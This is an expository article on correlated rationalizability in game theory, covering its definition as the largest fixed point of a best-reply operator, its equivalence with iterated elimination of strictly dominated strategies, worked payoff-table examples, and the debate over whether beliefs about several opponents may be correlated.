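# Correlated rationalizability: definition, largest fixed point, and comparison with iterated dominance and Nash equilibrium

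## What does it mean for a strategy to be rationalizable?

Correlated rationalizability is a solution concept in game theory, a rule for working out which choices in a game are reasonable to expect. It keeps, for each player, the strategies that a rational person could choose while believing that the other players are rational, that they believe everyone else is rational, and so on. Theorists use it to find out how far these assumptions alone narrow down behaviour, without the stronger assumption that the players have reached an equilibrium. The word "correlated" matters only with three or more players, and means that a player may believe that opponents' choices are related rather than independent.

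Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently developed rationalizability and published it in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Both required a player to treat the choices of different opponents as independent. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel explicitly introduced the version with correlated beliefs in 1987 and showed that it yields the same strategies as a much older procedure, the repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. Pearce had already alluded to both the concept and that result, as Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) point out in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*.

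### The basic vocabulary

A normal-form game consists of players i = 1, ..., n, a finite set S_i of strategies for each player, and a payoff function u_i that gives player i a number for every combination of strategies. Each player picks one strategy without seeing what the others pick. The payoffs are utilities that already include the player's attitude to risk, so a rational player cares about their average. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory*, stress that the theory does not require players to be selfish.

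Suppose two shops each set a high or a low price. If both set a high price, each earns 3. If both set a low price, each earns 1. If their prices differ, the low-priced shop earns 4 and the other earns nothing.

A *belief* μ_i ∈ Δ(S_-i) is a probability distribution over S_-i, the set of joint strategies of i's opponents. The expected payoff of a strategy s_i against this belief is the sum of μ_i(s_-i) · u_i(s_i, s_-i) over every s_-i in S_-i. A *best reply* to μ_i is a strategy in S_i that maximizes this sum. A shop that thinks its rival is equally likely to price high or low expects 1.5 from a high price and 2.5 from a low one, so the low price is its best reply.

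A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some fixed alternative gives a higher payoff against every joint strategy of the opponents. The low price strictly dominates the high one, since 4 exceeds 3 and 1 exceeds 0. The alternative may also be a *mixed strategy*, a lottery over the player's own *pure* strategies, each of which is a single strategy played for certain. Suppose you can guess which of two colours an opponent has picked, for a payoff of 4 if right and 0 if wrong, or stay out for a payoff of 1. Neither guess alone dominates staying out, because it might be wrong, but a coin toss between them does, because it averages 2 whichever colour the opponent picked.

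A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, pure or mixed, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. In the pricing game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both shops to choose the low price. A *product set* B = B_1 × ... × B_n contains every combination of strategies in which each player i uses a strategy from B_i, a subset of that player's strategies. Rationalizability gives a set of this form, since it lists strategies for each player and doesn't restrict how they can be combined.

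### Why rationality alone does not produce equilibrium

Dominance settles the pricing game, so nobody there needs to consider what the rival expects. In most games the best choice does depend on what the others do, and by 1984 economists dealt with this mainly by assuming that players would choose Nash equilibrium strategies. Bernheim objected that players choose without knowing the others' choices, so they can optimise only against what the others might do. A rational choice is then one that is "justifiable by an internally consistent system of beliefs", and those beliefs can be consistent without being correct. Nash equilibrium also requires that players' expectations match the strategies people actually play.

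Bernheim does not accept one defence of that extra requirement, which is that play among rational players will settle down over time. In a market, prices carry over from one round to the next and push the market towards balance, but nothing comparable links successive plays of a game. There is no meaningful process of adjustment if the players do not realise that they are repeating the game. If they do realise it, the whole series is a larger game in which they face the original problem again.

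Another defence of Nash equilibrium is that one equilibrium may be so salient that everyone expects it. Bernheim accepts this in some cases. If the players agree on an equilibrium beforehand, nobody gains by deviating alone, and a deviation would be possible but surprising. However, he objects that salience is a matter of psychology and often fails. In an example he takes from Thomas Schelling, two people must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Locals tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building, so two locals or two tourists usually meet. If a local has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, there is no obvious place to go.

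Games with several equilibria raise the same difficulty. With three players and two equilibria, one player may think that the first opponent expects one equilibrium and the second opponent expects the other. The player's best reply to that belief may not be part of either equilibrium, and opponents who realize this must consider that the player might choose it.

Bernheim therefore keeps only two premises. The first is that players assign probabilities to their opponents' choices and maximise expected payoff, as in Leonard Savage's axioms for choice under uncertainty. The second is that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He also takes the payoff functions to be common knowledge, a restriction he calls inessential. But Battigalli and colleagues regard common knowledge of other people's preferences as an idealisation, often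 a far-fetched one, that makes strategic thinking easier to analyse.

### The chain of justifications

Under the two premises, a strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the opponents. That belief may give an opponent's strategy positive probability only if that strategy is a best reply to some belief the opponent could hold. The opponent's belief must meet the same condition, and so on at every level.

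Each link in the chain adds one assumption about what players think. Battigalli and colleagues write R for "every player is rational", B(R) for "everyone believes R", and B(B(R)) for "everyone believes B(R)". Under R alone, a player may choose any strategy that is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do. Adding B(R) removes the strategies that can be justified only by believing an opponent might act irrationally, and each further level removes those whose justification fails one step later in the chain. The formal definition avoids this endless regress by using an operator on product sets of strategies, whose largest fixed point is exactly the set of strategies justified at every level.

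Rationalizability does not require players' beliefs to be true. Two players can hold internally consistent beliefs and choose rationalizable strategies, yet both be wrong about each other.

### A game of sixteen outcomes

The following game fits Bernheim's description of his introductory example. Player A chooses a row and player B chooses a column. The first table gives A's payoff for each of the sixteen outcomes, and the second gives B's.

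| A's payoff | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| **a2** | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| **a3** | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **a4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

| B's payoff | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| **a2** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **a3** | 0 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| **a4** | 0 | -2 | 0 | -1 |

The only Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, is (a2, b2), where each player gets 3. Both strategies are rationalizable, since A expects b2 because B expects a2, and B expects a2 because A expects b2.

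The strategy a1 is not part of any equilibrium, but A can still justify playing it. If A is sure that B will play b3, a1 gives A a payoff of 7, more than any other row. B might play b3 because B is sure of a3, against which b3 is the best column. B might expect a3 because B thinks A is sure of b1, against which a3 gives A a payoff of 7. And A could expect b1 because A thinks B is sure of a1, against which b1 is B's best column.

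That brings the reasoning back to a1 after four steps. A can repeat this cycle as often as necessary, so every level of the chain has a justification. All four strategies in the cycle (a1, a3, b1 and b3) are therefore rationalizable. The players may still be unhappy with the result. If A plays a1 expecting b3 while B plays b1 expecting a1, B has guessed right and gets 7, but A has guessed wrong and gets 0.

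Certainty of this kind is unrealistic, and Bernheim says he uses it only for exposition. The loop still holds when the players have considerable doubt. If A assigns probability q to b3 and the rest to b1, a1 has an expected payoff of 7q and a2 has a payoff of 5 either way, so a1 is a best reply whenever q is at least 5/7, or about 71%. The same threshold applies to the other three steps.

The fourth row, a4, gives A a payoff of 10 against b4 and 0 against the other three columns, where a2 gives at least 3. A can therefore justify a4 only by assigning b4 a probability of at least 3/13, about 23%, since a2 has a higher expected payoff below that.

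B, however, has no reason to play b4. A coin toss between b1 and b3 gives B an average of 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 0 against a1, a2, a3 and a4 in turn, while b4 gives 1, 1, 1 and -1. The coin toss strictly dominates b4, so whatever B believes about A, at least one of b1 and b3 has a higher expected payoff than b4. No single column strictly dominates b4, because b1 gives B less than b4 does against a3, b2 gives less against a4, and b3 gives less against a1.

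If A is sure that B is rational, A must give b4 probability zero. Then a4 gives A 0 for certain and a2 gives 3 or 5, so a rational A will not play a4. A's rationality alone does not rule out a4, since a4 is the best reply to b4. A rational A could play it if A thought that B had at least a 23% chance of playing b4 by mistake. The rationalizable strategies are therefore a1, a2 and a3 for A and b1, b2 and b3 for B, which leaves nine of the sixteen outcomes.

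Bernheim notes in favour of the corners, each player's first and third strategies, that if both players keep to them and are equally good at outguessing each other, each averages 3.5, which is more than the 3 they get in equilibrium. This is weak support for playing a corner, because a player who thought b1 and b3 equally likely would do best with a2, which gives 5 against either. A corner appeals only to a player who feels able to predict which one the opponent will pick.

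Less sophisticated players of the same game might simply choose a best reply to the opponent's last move. If play starts at (a1, b1), A switches to a3, B switches to b3, A returns to a1, and B returns to b1. This cycle repeats forever and never reaches the equilibrium. Bernheim proves that in any finite game, this process eventually stays among strategies that players can justify with loops of forecasts held with certainty, like the one above, or with chains of such forecasts. It need not reach a Nash equilibrium. So if we lower the standard of rationality enough for the argument from repetition to apply, that argument supports the rationalizable set better than it supports equilibrium.

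A strategy can be rationalizable even when the beliefs that support it are implausible. Bernheim gives an example from Mark Machina in which two people each name a positive integer. The lower number wins 1, the higher loses 1, and both get 0 if they tie. Naming 1 never does worse than naming a higher number and sometimes does better. But 5 is a best reply for a player who is sure that the opponent will say 6, 6 is a best reply to 7, and so on. Because there is no largest integer, this chain can continue forever, so every positive integer is rationalizable. Bernheim finds nothing strictly irrational in this, since a player who is certain that the opponent will say 6 cannot do better than saying 5, but he finds such certainty implausible. He proposes a refinement that requires every player to give each strategy at least some tiny probability, and in this game only 1 survives it.

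## How is the set defined, and why does a largest fixed point exist?

An *operator* ρ replaces the endless chain of justifications. It maps each product set of strategies B to the product set of strategies that rational players could choose if each were certain that the opponents would play strategies in B.

To state this exactly, write B_-i for the joint strategies that player i's opponents can form from their own parts of B, and Δ(B_-i) for the beliefs that give positive probability only to those joint strategies. Then:

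ρ_i(B) = { s_i ∈ S_i : s_i is a best reply to some μ_i ∈ Δ(B_-i) }

ρ(B) = ρ_1(B) × ... × ρ_n(B)

ρ_i(B) does not depend on player i's own part of B. The opponents' parts limit what i may believe, but i chooses from all of S_i, so a best reply must do at least as well as every strategy in S_i, including those outside i's part of B.

The resulting set can therefore be quite different from the original. In the game of sixteen outcomes, ρ turns {a4} × {b4} into {a4} × {b1, b3}. Player A's best reply to b4 is a4, with a payoff of 10. Player B's best replies to a4 are b1 and b3, which each give a payoff of 0, compared with -2 for b2 and -1 for b4. If a product set B contains no strategies for some opponent of i, then i has no possible belief and ρ_i(B) is empty. The empty product set is therefore always a trivial fixed point of ρ.

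### Other operators of the same kind

Bernheim writes Λ (capital lambda) for an operator that is the same as ρ except that it allows only independent beliefs. With two players, each has a single opponent, so Λ and ρ are identical. He also writes λ (lowercase) for an operator that allows only beliefs that are certain of one joint strategy. For example, suppose that guessing an opponent's colour correctly gives a payoff of 4, guessing wrongly gives 0, and staying out now gives 3. A player who thinks the two colours equally likely expects 2 from either guess and does best to stay out, so ρ and Λ keep staying out. A player who is certain of the colour always prefers to guess, so λ removes staying out.

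Apt's *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* covers these cases with a single operator, GR (for "global rationalizability"), which leaves open what kinds of belief the players may hold. GR equals ρ when beliefs are correlated and Λ when they are independent.

S_i contains only pure strategies, and leaving out mixed strategies does no harm. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of the pure strategies in it, so the mixed strategy can be a best reply to a belief only if each of those pure strategies is too. Bernheim shows, for independent beliefs, that every pure strategy in a rationalizable mixed strategy is rationalizable.

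The converse is false. Both a1 and a3 are rationalizable in the game of sixteen outcomes, but a coin toss between them is never a best reply. The coin toss gives A expected payoffs of 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 0 against the four columns, while a2 gives 5, 3, 5 and 0. The two do equally well only if A is certain that B will play b4, and then a4 is better than both.

### Three definitions of the set

A *best reply set* is a product set B with B ⊆ ρ(B), where ⊆ means that each player's part of the first set lies inside that player's part of the second. Every strategy in B is then a best reply to some belief about strategies in B. Battigalli and colleagues say that such a set has the "best reply property", and Yildiz (2015), in *14.123 Microeconomics III*, calls it "closed under rational behavior".

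Brandenburger and Dekel's *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (1987) defines the correlated rationalizable set R as the componentwise union of all best reply sets. From here on, R means this set, not the assumption that every player is rational. A strategy of player i is in R_i if it belongs to player i's part of at least one best reply set.

In the game with sixteen outcomes, one best reply set is {a2} × {b2}, the Nash equilibrium, and another is {a1, a3} × {b1, b3}, the cycle in which each forecast is certain. Taking the union of each player's strategies gives {a1, a2, a3} × {b1, b2, b3}, which has nine outcomes. Five of these come from the two original sets. The other four, such as (a1, b2), combine a strategy from one set with a strategy from the other.

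The second definition makes R the largest fixed point of ρ, meaning the product set that satisfies ρ(B) = B and contains every other such set. A best reply set must justify all its own members, and a fixed point must also contain every strategy it justifies. The set {a1, a3} × {b1, b3} is not a fixed point because it justifies a2 and b2 without containing them. If A thinks b1 and b3 are equally likely, a2 gives an expected payoff of 5, while a1 and a3 each give 3.5. Likewise, if B thinks a1 and a3 are equally likely, b2 gives 5, while b1 and b3 each give 3.5. Applying ρ to this set once gives all nine outcomes.

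The third definition is a procedure. It starts with the whole game S, applies ρ repeatedly to get ρ(S), ρ²(S), and so on, and keeps the strategies that are in every set of the sequence. Battigalli and colleagues define rationalizability this way because they find it the most intuitive. The first round, ρ(S), requires only rationality. The second, ρ²(S), also requires the belief that the others are rational, and each later round adds another level of the chain.

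*Rationalizability and Iterated Elimination of Dominated Actions* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) shows that the original idea of an endless chain of justifications agrees with the first definition. If a strategy has a justification at every level, then the strategies in its chain, grouped by player, form a best reply set, because each is a best reply to a belief about strategies one step further along the chain. Conversely, any strategy in a best reply set has an endless chain, because the beliefs that justify it involve only strategies in the same set, which are justified in the same way. For example, the four-step cycle that starts from a1 produces the set {a1, a3} × {b1, b3}.

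### Why the definitions agree in finite games

The proof depends on ρ being monotone, which means that if B ⊆ C then ρ(B) ⊆ ρ(C). If a strategy s_i is in ρ_i(B), it is a best reply to some belief that gives positive probability only to joint strategies in B_-i. Those joint strategies are also in C_-i, so the same belief is allowed when the set is C. In both cases s_i is compared with every strategy in S_i, so it is still a best reply and is therefore in ρ_i(C).

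Apt notes that this argument fails if players must give positive probability to every strategy left in the set, as in a cautious version of rationalizability that Pearce studied. Adding a strategy to the set then rules out all the earlier beliefs, because they gave the new strategy probability zero.

Monotonicity implies that the player-by-player union of best reply sets is also a best reply set. Let D be this union for two best reply sets B and C, and take any strategy in D_i. Suppose it comes from B_i, since the argument for C_i is the same. Because B is a best reply set, the strategy is in ρ_i(B), and because B ⊆ D, monotonicity puts it in ρ_i(D). The same reasoning works for any number of sets, so the union R of all best reply sets is itself a best reply set, and it contains every other one.

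R is therefore a fixed point. Since R ⊆ ρ(R), applying ρ to both sides gives ρ(R) ⊆ ρ(ρ(R)), so ρ(R) is also a best reply set. But R contains every best reply set, so ρ(R) ⊆ R, and the two are equal. Every other fixed point is also a best reply set and lies inside R. So the first two definitions give the same set.

The third definition uses the sequence S, ρ(S), ρ²(S) and so on. Since S contains every strategy, ρ(S) ⊆ S. Because ρ is monotone, applying it to both sides gives ρ²(S) ⊆ ρ(S), and repeating this shows that each set contains the next. A strategy that drops out therefore never returns, even though ρ tests every strategy in the original game again in each round.

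The sets in the sequence also never become empty. A player with finitely many strategies has a best reply to any belief, because a finite list of expected payoffs has a maximum. If the current set contains at least one strategy for every player, then each player can hold some belief about the opponents' strategies in that set, and a best reply to that belief is in the next set.

Since the sets can only shrink and every player always keeps a strategy, the process must stop. Battigalli and colleagues show that the number of rounds that remove anything is at most the sum of |S_i| - 1 over all players, where |S_i| is the number of strategies that player i starts with. Let X be the set where the process stops. Then ρ(X) = X, so X is a fixed point and X ⊆ R. Conversely, R ⊆ S, and applying ρ repeatedly leaves R unchanged while turning S into the later sets of the sequence, so each of those sets,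 including X, contains R. Therefore X = R, and R is never empty.

The same reasoning shows that the order of removal makes no difference. Suppose in each round we remove only some of the strategies that are not best replies to any belief about the current set X, and continue until none are left. We never remove a member of R, because R ⊆ X implies R = ρ(R) ⊆ ρ(X). When we stop, every strategy in X is also in ρ(X), so X is a best reply set and lies inside R. Apt proves a general version of this result for monotone operators.

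### Applying the operator round by round

The table shows what happens in the game of sixteen outcomes.

| Set | A's strategies | B's strategies | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | a1, a2, a3, a4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | |
| ρ(S) | a1, a2, a3, a4 | b1, b2, b3 | b4 |
| ρ²(S) | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3 | a4 |
| ρ³(S) | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3 | nothing |

In the first round, each of A's four rows is a best reply to some column: a1 to b3, a2 to b2, a3 to b1 and a4 to b4. The columns b1, b2 and b3 are best replies to a1, a2 and a3 respectively. But b4 is not a best reply to any belief about A's play, because playing b1 and b3 with equal probability gives B a higher payoff whatever A does. The row a4 survives this round because A may still believe that B will play b4.

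In the second round, beliefs can put weight only on b1, b2 and b3. Against each of these, a4 yields 0 and a2 yields at least 3, so a4 is eliminated. In the third round, the remaining strategies justify one another as they did in the first, and neither a4 nor b4 can return. The process therefore reaches R after two rounds, although the bound for this game is six.

The more rounds the elimination takes, the more the players must reason about each other. Here it is enough that both players are rational and that each believes the other is, because any strategy consistent with these two assumptions is also consistent with all the later assumptions about beliefs.

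Other games take as many rounds as the bound allows. In this example from Battigalli and colleagues, the first table gives the row player's payoffs and the second gives the column player's.

| Row player's payoff | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **M** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 3 |

| Column player's payoff | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **M** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
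| **B** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The column player gets 0 from r in every row and at least 1 from l, so round 1 eliminates r. Without r, row B gives 1 while an even mix of T and M averages 1.5, so round 2 eliminates B. Without B, l is better than c against both remaining rows, so round 3 eliminates c. Against l, T gives 3 and M gives 0, so round 4 eliminates M. Only T and l remain after four rounds, the maximum for a game with three strategies on each side. Each round depends on the one before it, so the prediction relies on four levels of assumptions, from the players' rationality up to beliefs about beliefs about beliefs.

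To show that a strategy is rationalizable, it is enough to find one best reply set that contains it, without working out the rest of R. To rule a strategy out, it is usually easier to start with the whole game and apply ρ repeatedly until the strategy is eliminated.

We start from the whole game because ρ can have smaller fixed points. In the game of sixteen outcomes, {a2} × {b2} is a fixed point, since a2 is A's only best reply to b2 and b2 is B's only best reply to a2. If we started with that set, ρ would return it unchanged, and we would miss the other four rationalizable strategies. Checking the possible sets one by one shows that the game's only fixed points are the empty set, {a2} × {b2} and R.

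### Tarski's theorem

The existence of a largest fixed point is a special case of a general theorem about ordered collections. The theorem, from Tarski's *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (1955), applies to any *complete lattice*, an ordered collection in which every group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The least upper bound is the smallest member of the collection that is at least as large as everything in the group, and the greatest lower bound is the largest member that is at least as small as everything in it.

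Tarski proves that any monotone function f from a complete lattice to itself has at least one fixed point, and that its fixed points also form a complete lattice. The largest fixed point is the least upper bound of all x for which x ≤ f(x), and the smallest is the greatest lower bound of all x for which f(x) ≤ x. Tarski and Bronisław Knaster proved a version for collections of sets in 1927, and Tarski found the general theorem in 1939.

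The product sets of a game, ordered by inclusion in every component, form a complete lattice. The least upper bound of a collection of product sets is their componentwise union, and the greatest lower bound is their componentwise intersection. With ρ in place of f, the condition x ≤ f(x) becomes B ⊆ ρ(B), which is the definition of a best reply set. Tarski's formula for the largest fixed point is therefore the same as Brandenburger and Dekel's definition of R, and the argument above that R is a fixed point is Tarski's.

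This part of the theorem is enough for a finite game. The smallest fixed point of ρ is the empty set, and the existence of R does not depend on the structure of the fixed points in between. The theorem does not guarantee that the largest fixed point is nonempty, but in finite games it is, because every belief has a best reply.

Tarski's theorem also does not show that applying ρ repeatedly will reach R. *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* (Cousot and Cousot, 1979) shows how to reach fixed points by applying the function repeatedly, continuing beyond infinitely many steps if necessary. Finite games have only finitely many product sets, so a shrinking sequence must stop changing after finitely many rounds. In some infinite games, the sequence must continue beyond infinitely many rounds.

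### Why each strategy must face the whole original game

Each strategy must be compared with all of the player's strategies, including those no longer in the set. Otherwise, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a set containing only cooperation for each player would pass the test because there would be no other strategy to compare it with, even though defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does.

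In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players cooperates (C) or defects (D). Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The two shops' pricing game has this form, with the high price as C and the low price as D.

Since D strictly dominates C, ρ removes C for both players in the first round, and R is {D} × {D}. Consider, by contrast, a restricted operator ρ̄ that keeps a strategy in B_i if it is at least as good as every other strategy *in B_i* against some belief about the opponents' strategies in B. Each player has only one strategy in {C} × {C}, so ρ̄ keeps C for both players, and {C} × {C} is a fixed point of ρ̄. For the same reason, {D} × {D} is also a fixed point.

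A largest fixed point would have to contain both of these sets, and the only product set that does so is the whole game. But the whole game is not a fixed point, because ρ̄ maps it to {D} × {D}. The restricted operator ρ̄ therefore has no largest fixed point.

Tarski's theorem does not apply because ρ̄ is not monotone. The set {C} × {C} is a subset of the game's full set of strategy profiles, yet ρ̄ returns {C} × {C} for the smaller set and {D} × {D} for the larger one. Enlarging the set allows more beliefs, which can only help a strategy survive, but under ρ̄ it also adds competing strategies, which can eliminate it. Under ρ the competing strategies never change, so enlarging the set can only help a strategy survive.

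The restricted comparison also leaves out strategies the player could choose. Excluding a strategy from B means predicting that the player will not choose it, but the player still can. In the pricing game, a shop that is certain its rival will set a high price can still set a low one and earn 4 instead of 3, so {C} × {C} does not justify cooperation.

In finite games, however, ρ̄ also leads to R if we start from the whole game. Suppose that the two operators have produced the same set X so far, and that s_i is a best strategy *in X_i* against some belief about the opponents' strategies in X. Let t_i be a best reply to that belief among all the strategies in S_i. Then t_i is in ρ_i(X), and because the sets only shrink, t_i is also in X_i. So s_i does at least as well as t_i against this belief, which makes s_i a best reply in the whole game too. The two operators therefore produce the same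 set at every step.

This is why, in a finite game, it makes no difference that Pearce compares strategies within the reduced game while Bernheim compares them within the original one. The argument requires that t_i exists, but in some infinite games a player has no best reply to certain beliefs. In such games the two procedures can end at different sets, and Apt concludes that strategies should be compared within the original game.

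## Does it matter whether beliefs about several opponents may be correlated?

Correlation matters only in games with three or more players, since in a two-player game each player has a single opponent. With two opponents, a belief is independent if the probability of each pair of choices equals the probability of one choice times the probability of the other. Suppose one opponent chooses U or D and the other chooses L or R. A belief that gives (U, L) and (D, R) a probability of one half each is correlated. Each opponent is equally likely to make either choice under this belief, but an independent belief with the same probabilities for each choice would give all four pairs a probability of one quarter.

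The proof that ρ has a largest fixed point also works for Λ, the operator that allows only independent beliefs. An independent belief about a product set is also an independent belief about any larger product set, so Λ is monotone, and its largest fixed point is the set of independently rationalizable strategies. The proof never averages beliefs, so it works even though an average of independent beliefs may be correlated. For example, certainty of (U, L) and certainty of (D, R) are both independent beliefs, but their average is the half-and-half belief above.

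Allowing correlation can add rationalizable strategies but never removes any. Every independent belief is also a belief that ρ allows, so Λ(B) ⊆ ρ(B) for any B. If I is the independently rationalizable set, then I = Λ(I) ⊆ ρ(I), so I is a best reply set and is contained in R.

Allowing correlated beliefs often adds no rationalizable strategies. Hammond (1991) notes in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour* that the correlated and independent versions coincide whenever each player has only two strategies. If a strategy is not a best reply to any joint strategy of the opponents, the player's other strategy has a higher payoff against all of them, so no belief can justify the first. If it is a best reply to some joint strategy, certainty of that joint strategy justifies it and is an independent belief. The two versions can therefore differ only if some player has at least three strategies and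 two opponents with at least two strategies each.

### A three-player game in which the answer changes

Brandenburger and Dekel give an example of this minimum size. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A, B or C. Each cell lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Choices of players 1 and 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(U, L)** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 0.7 | 1, 1, 0 |
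| **(U, R)** | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **(D, L)** | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| **(D, R)** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0.7 | 0, 0, 1 |

For player 3, A is a bet that player 1 chooses U, and C is a bet that player 1 chooses D. B is a bet that the other two match by choosing (U, L) or (D, R), and its payoff is only 0.7 if they do. If player 3 thinks (U, L) and (D, R) each have probability one half, A and C each have an expected payoff of 0.5 and B has 0.7, so B is the best reply.

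No independent belief can justify B. Let p be the probability that player 1 chooses U and q the probability that player 2 chooses L. Then A gives p, C gives 1 - p, and B gives

0.7 × [pq + (1 - p)(1 - q)].

The expression in brackets is a weighted average of p and 1 - p, with weights q and 1 - q, so it cannot exceed the larger of p and 1 - p. B therefore gives at most 0.7 times the payoff of the better of A and C. With p = q = 1/2, for example, B gives 0.35, while A and C each give 0.5.

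The argument works for any payoff of at least 0.5 and below 1 in place of 0.7. If the payoff is below 1, B is never a best reply to independent beliefs, and if it is at least 0.5, B is a best reply to the half-and-half belief. Player 3 also does not have to be certain of a match. With a payoff of 0.7 and U and D equally likely, B is a best reply whenever the probability of a match is at least 5/7, or about 71%.

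With correlated beliefs, every strategy in the game is rationalizable. For player 3, A is a best reply if she is certain of U, C if she is certain of D, and B if she holds the half-and-half belief. For player 1, U is a best reply if he is certain of (L, B), and D if he is certain of (R, B), with a payoff of 2 in each case. Player 2 can justify L and R in the same way. So ρ removes nothing, and the set R contains all twelve outcomes.

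With independent beliefs, only one outcome remains:

1. Player 3 drops B, since no independent belief justifies it.
2. Against A and C, U always gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and D gives 0, while L gives player 2 a payoff of 1 and R gives 0. Players 1 and 2 drop D and R.
3. Player 3 is now certain of U and drops C, which leaves (U, L, A).

Only player 3 needs a correlated belief. Player 1 can justify D with an independent belief, certainty of (R, B), but this requires player 1 to think that player 3 may choose B. The beliefs one player is allowed to hold about two others therefore affect what those two may do.

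### Do correlated beliefs make sense?

Bernheim called such correlation "nonsensical" in a purely noncooperative setting, where each player acts alone. In his view, any two players' choices are independent events by definition, because neither can affect the other. He accepted that communication could connect them, but thought a model should then include the communication in the game, which makes the choices in the larger game independent again. He added that one could easily drop the independence restriction to allow for informal communication beforehand.

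Brandenburger and Dekel think the choice between independent and correlated beliefs depends on the situation. Independent beliefs suit a "laboratory", in which the model includes every device that could coordinate the players, and the players sit in separate rooms before they learn which game they will play. Correlated beliefs seem more appropriate when players can coordinate through many signals that the model leaves out. Economists call such signals sunspots if they don't directly affect anyone's payoff.

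Hammond finds this defence unsatisfactory because it's unclear how much correlation a device outside the model can produce. If there is such a device, such as a traffic light at a crossroads, he thinks it should be modelled as part of the game.

Correlated beliefs can also be defended without a correlating device. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, points out that what player 3 expects of player 1 may depend on what player 3 expects of player 2, even if players 1 and 2 act independently. For example, everyone may know that players 1 and 2 went to the same business school, while player 3 does not know what the school teaches. Player 3 would then expect them to act alike without being able to predict what they will do.

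In the three-player game, suppose player 3 thinks it equally likely that the school teaches its students to choose U and L or to choose D and R. Each graduate follows the teaching nine times in ten, independently of the other. They match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so B's expected payoff is about 0.57, while A and C each give 0.5. If player 3 knew that the school teaches U and L, A would give 0.9 and B would still give 0.57. B is the best choice here only because player 3 does not know which pair the school teaches.

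This is a good answer to Bernheim, because independent choices imply independent beliefs only if the player is certain about everything that bears on both opponents. Putting laboratory subjects in separate rooms does not guarantee independent beliefs, since the subjects may have had the same schooling.

Hammond accepts this kind of correlation. He thinks it implausible for a player to believe, without some correlating device, that their *own* choice is correlated with someone else's, but entirely reasonable to believe that two other people's choices are correlated with each other. For example, identical twins may each feel that they choose independently, while everyone else sees them make the same choices.

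### How far shared background can go

Brandenburger (2007), in *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?*, tests Aumann's idea formally. The paper assumes that each opponent observes something before choosing, and that an outsider who knew both observations would regard the choices as independent. Under these assumptions, a player who believes the opponents' choices are correlated must also believe their observations are correlated.

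In a normal-form game, every belief about two opponents can arise in this way. The background factor can determine a pair of strategies with the probabilities in the belief, and each opponent can observe and play their own strategy from that pair.

This is no longer true if the game itself includes private information. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a coin that only they see. Ann then chooses Up or Down, and Bob chooses Left or Right. An observer believes that:

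- they never choose Up and Left when both coins land heads;
- they never choose Up and Right when only Bob's coin lands heads;
- they never choose Down and Left when only Ann's coin lands heads;
- they sometimes choose Up and Left when both coins land tails.

No background factor that is independent of the coins can produce this pattern. If, given the factor's value, Ann has any chance of choosing Up after heads, Bob must choose Right after heads, so Ann can never choose Up after tails. If she instead always chooses Down after heads, Bob can never choose Left after tails. In both cases, they never choose Up and Left together when both coins land tails.

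Brandenburger adapted this proof from a theorem in quantum mechanics about whether hidden variables can explain correlations between particles. He concludes that some coordination cannot be reduced to separate choices, and may require Ann and Bob to communicate after they see their coins. In games of this kind, a theorist who insists that players act separately would have to exclude some correlated beliefs, but would not have to exclude them all, as Bernheim did.

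### Can experience correct a correlated belief?

Even when opponents choose independently, a player may not learn this. In the three-player game, suppose players 1 and 2 each toss a fair coin to choose a strategy, while player 3 always chooses B. Neither of the first two can do better, since each of their strategies has an expected payoff of 1. Player 3 knows that each opponent splits evenly between the two strategies but believes that their choices always match.

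*Correlated-belief equilibrium* (Tsakas 2016) uses its title as the name for this kind of situation. Every player is right about how often each opponent uses each strategy, but may be wrong about how the opponents' choices are correlated. Here player 3 expects 0.7 from B but gets 0.35 on average, less than the 0.5 from A. Watching each opponent separately would never reveal the mistake. Player 3 would have to observe both opponents' choices together, or notice that B gives a positive payoff only half the time.

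Tsakas shows that every strategy in such an equilibrium is correlated rationalizable. These strategies need not be independently rationalizable, and B is not. So the argument that players would learn to hold independent beliefs depends on what they can observe.

### Correlation that comes from beliefs about beliefs

In 2008 Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg proposed a source of correlation inside the game, as Du (2012) explains in *Correlated Equilibrium and Higher Order Beliefs about Play*. Each player has a *hierarchy of beliefs*: a belief about what the others will do, a belief about what the others believe, and so on. If player 3 thinks that the hierarchies of players 1 and 2 are correlated, player 3 can also expect their choices to be correlated. Brandenburger and Friedenberg call this *intrinsic* correlation, and they call correlation produced by outside signals *extrinsic*.

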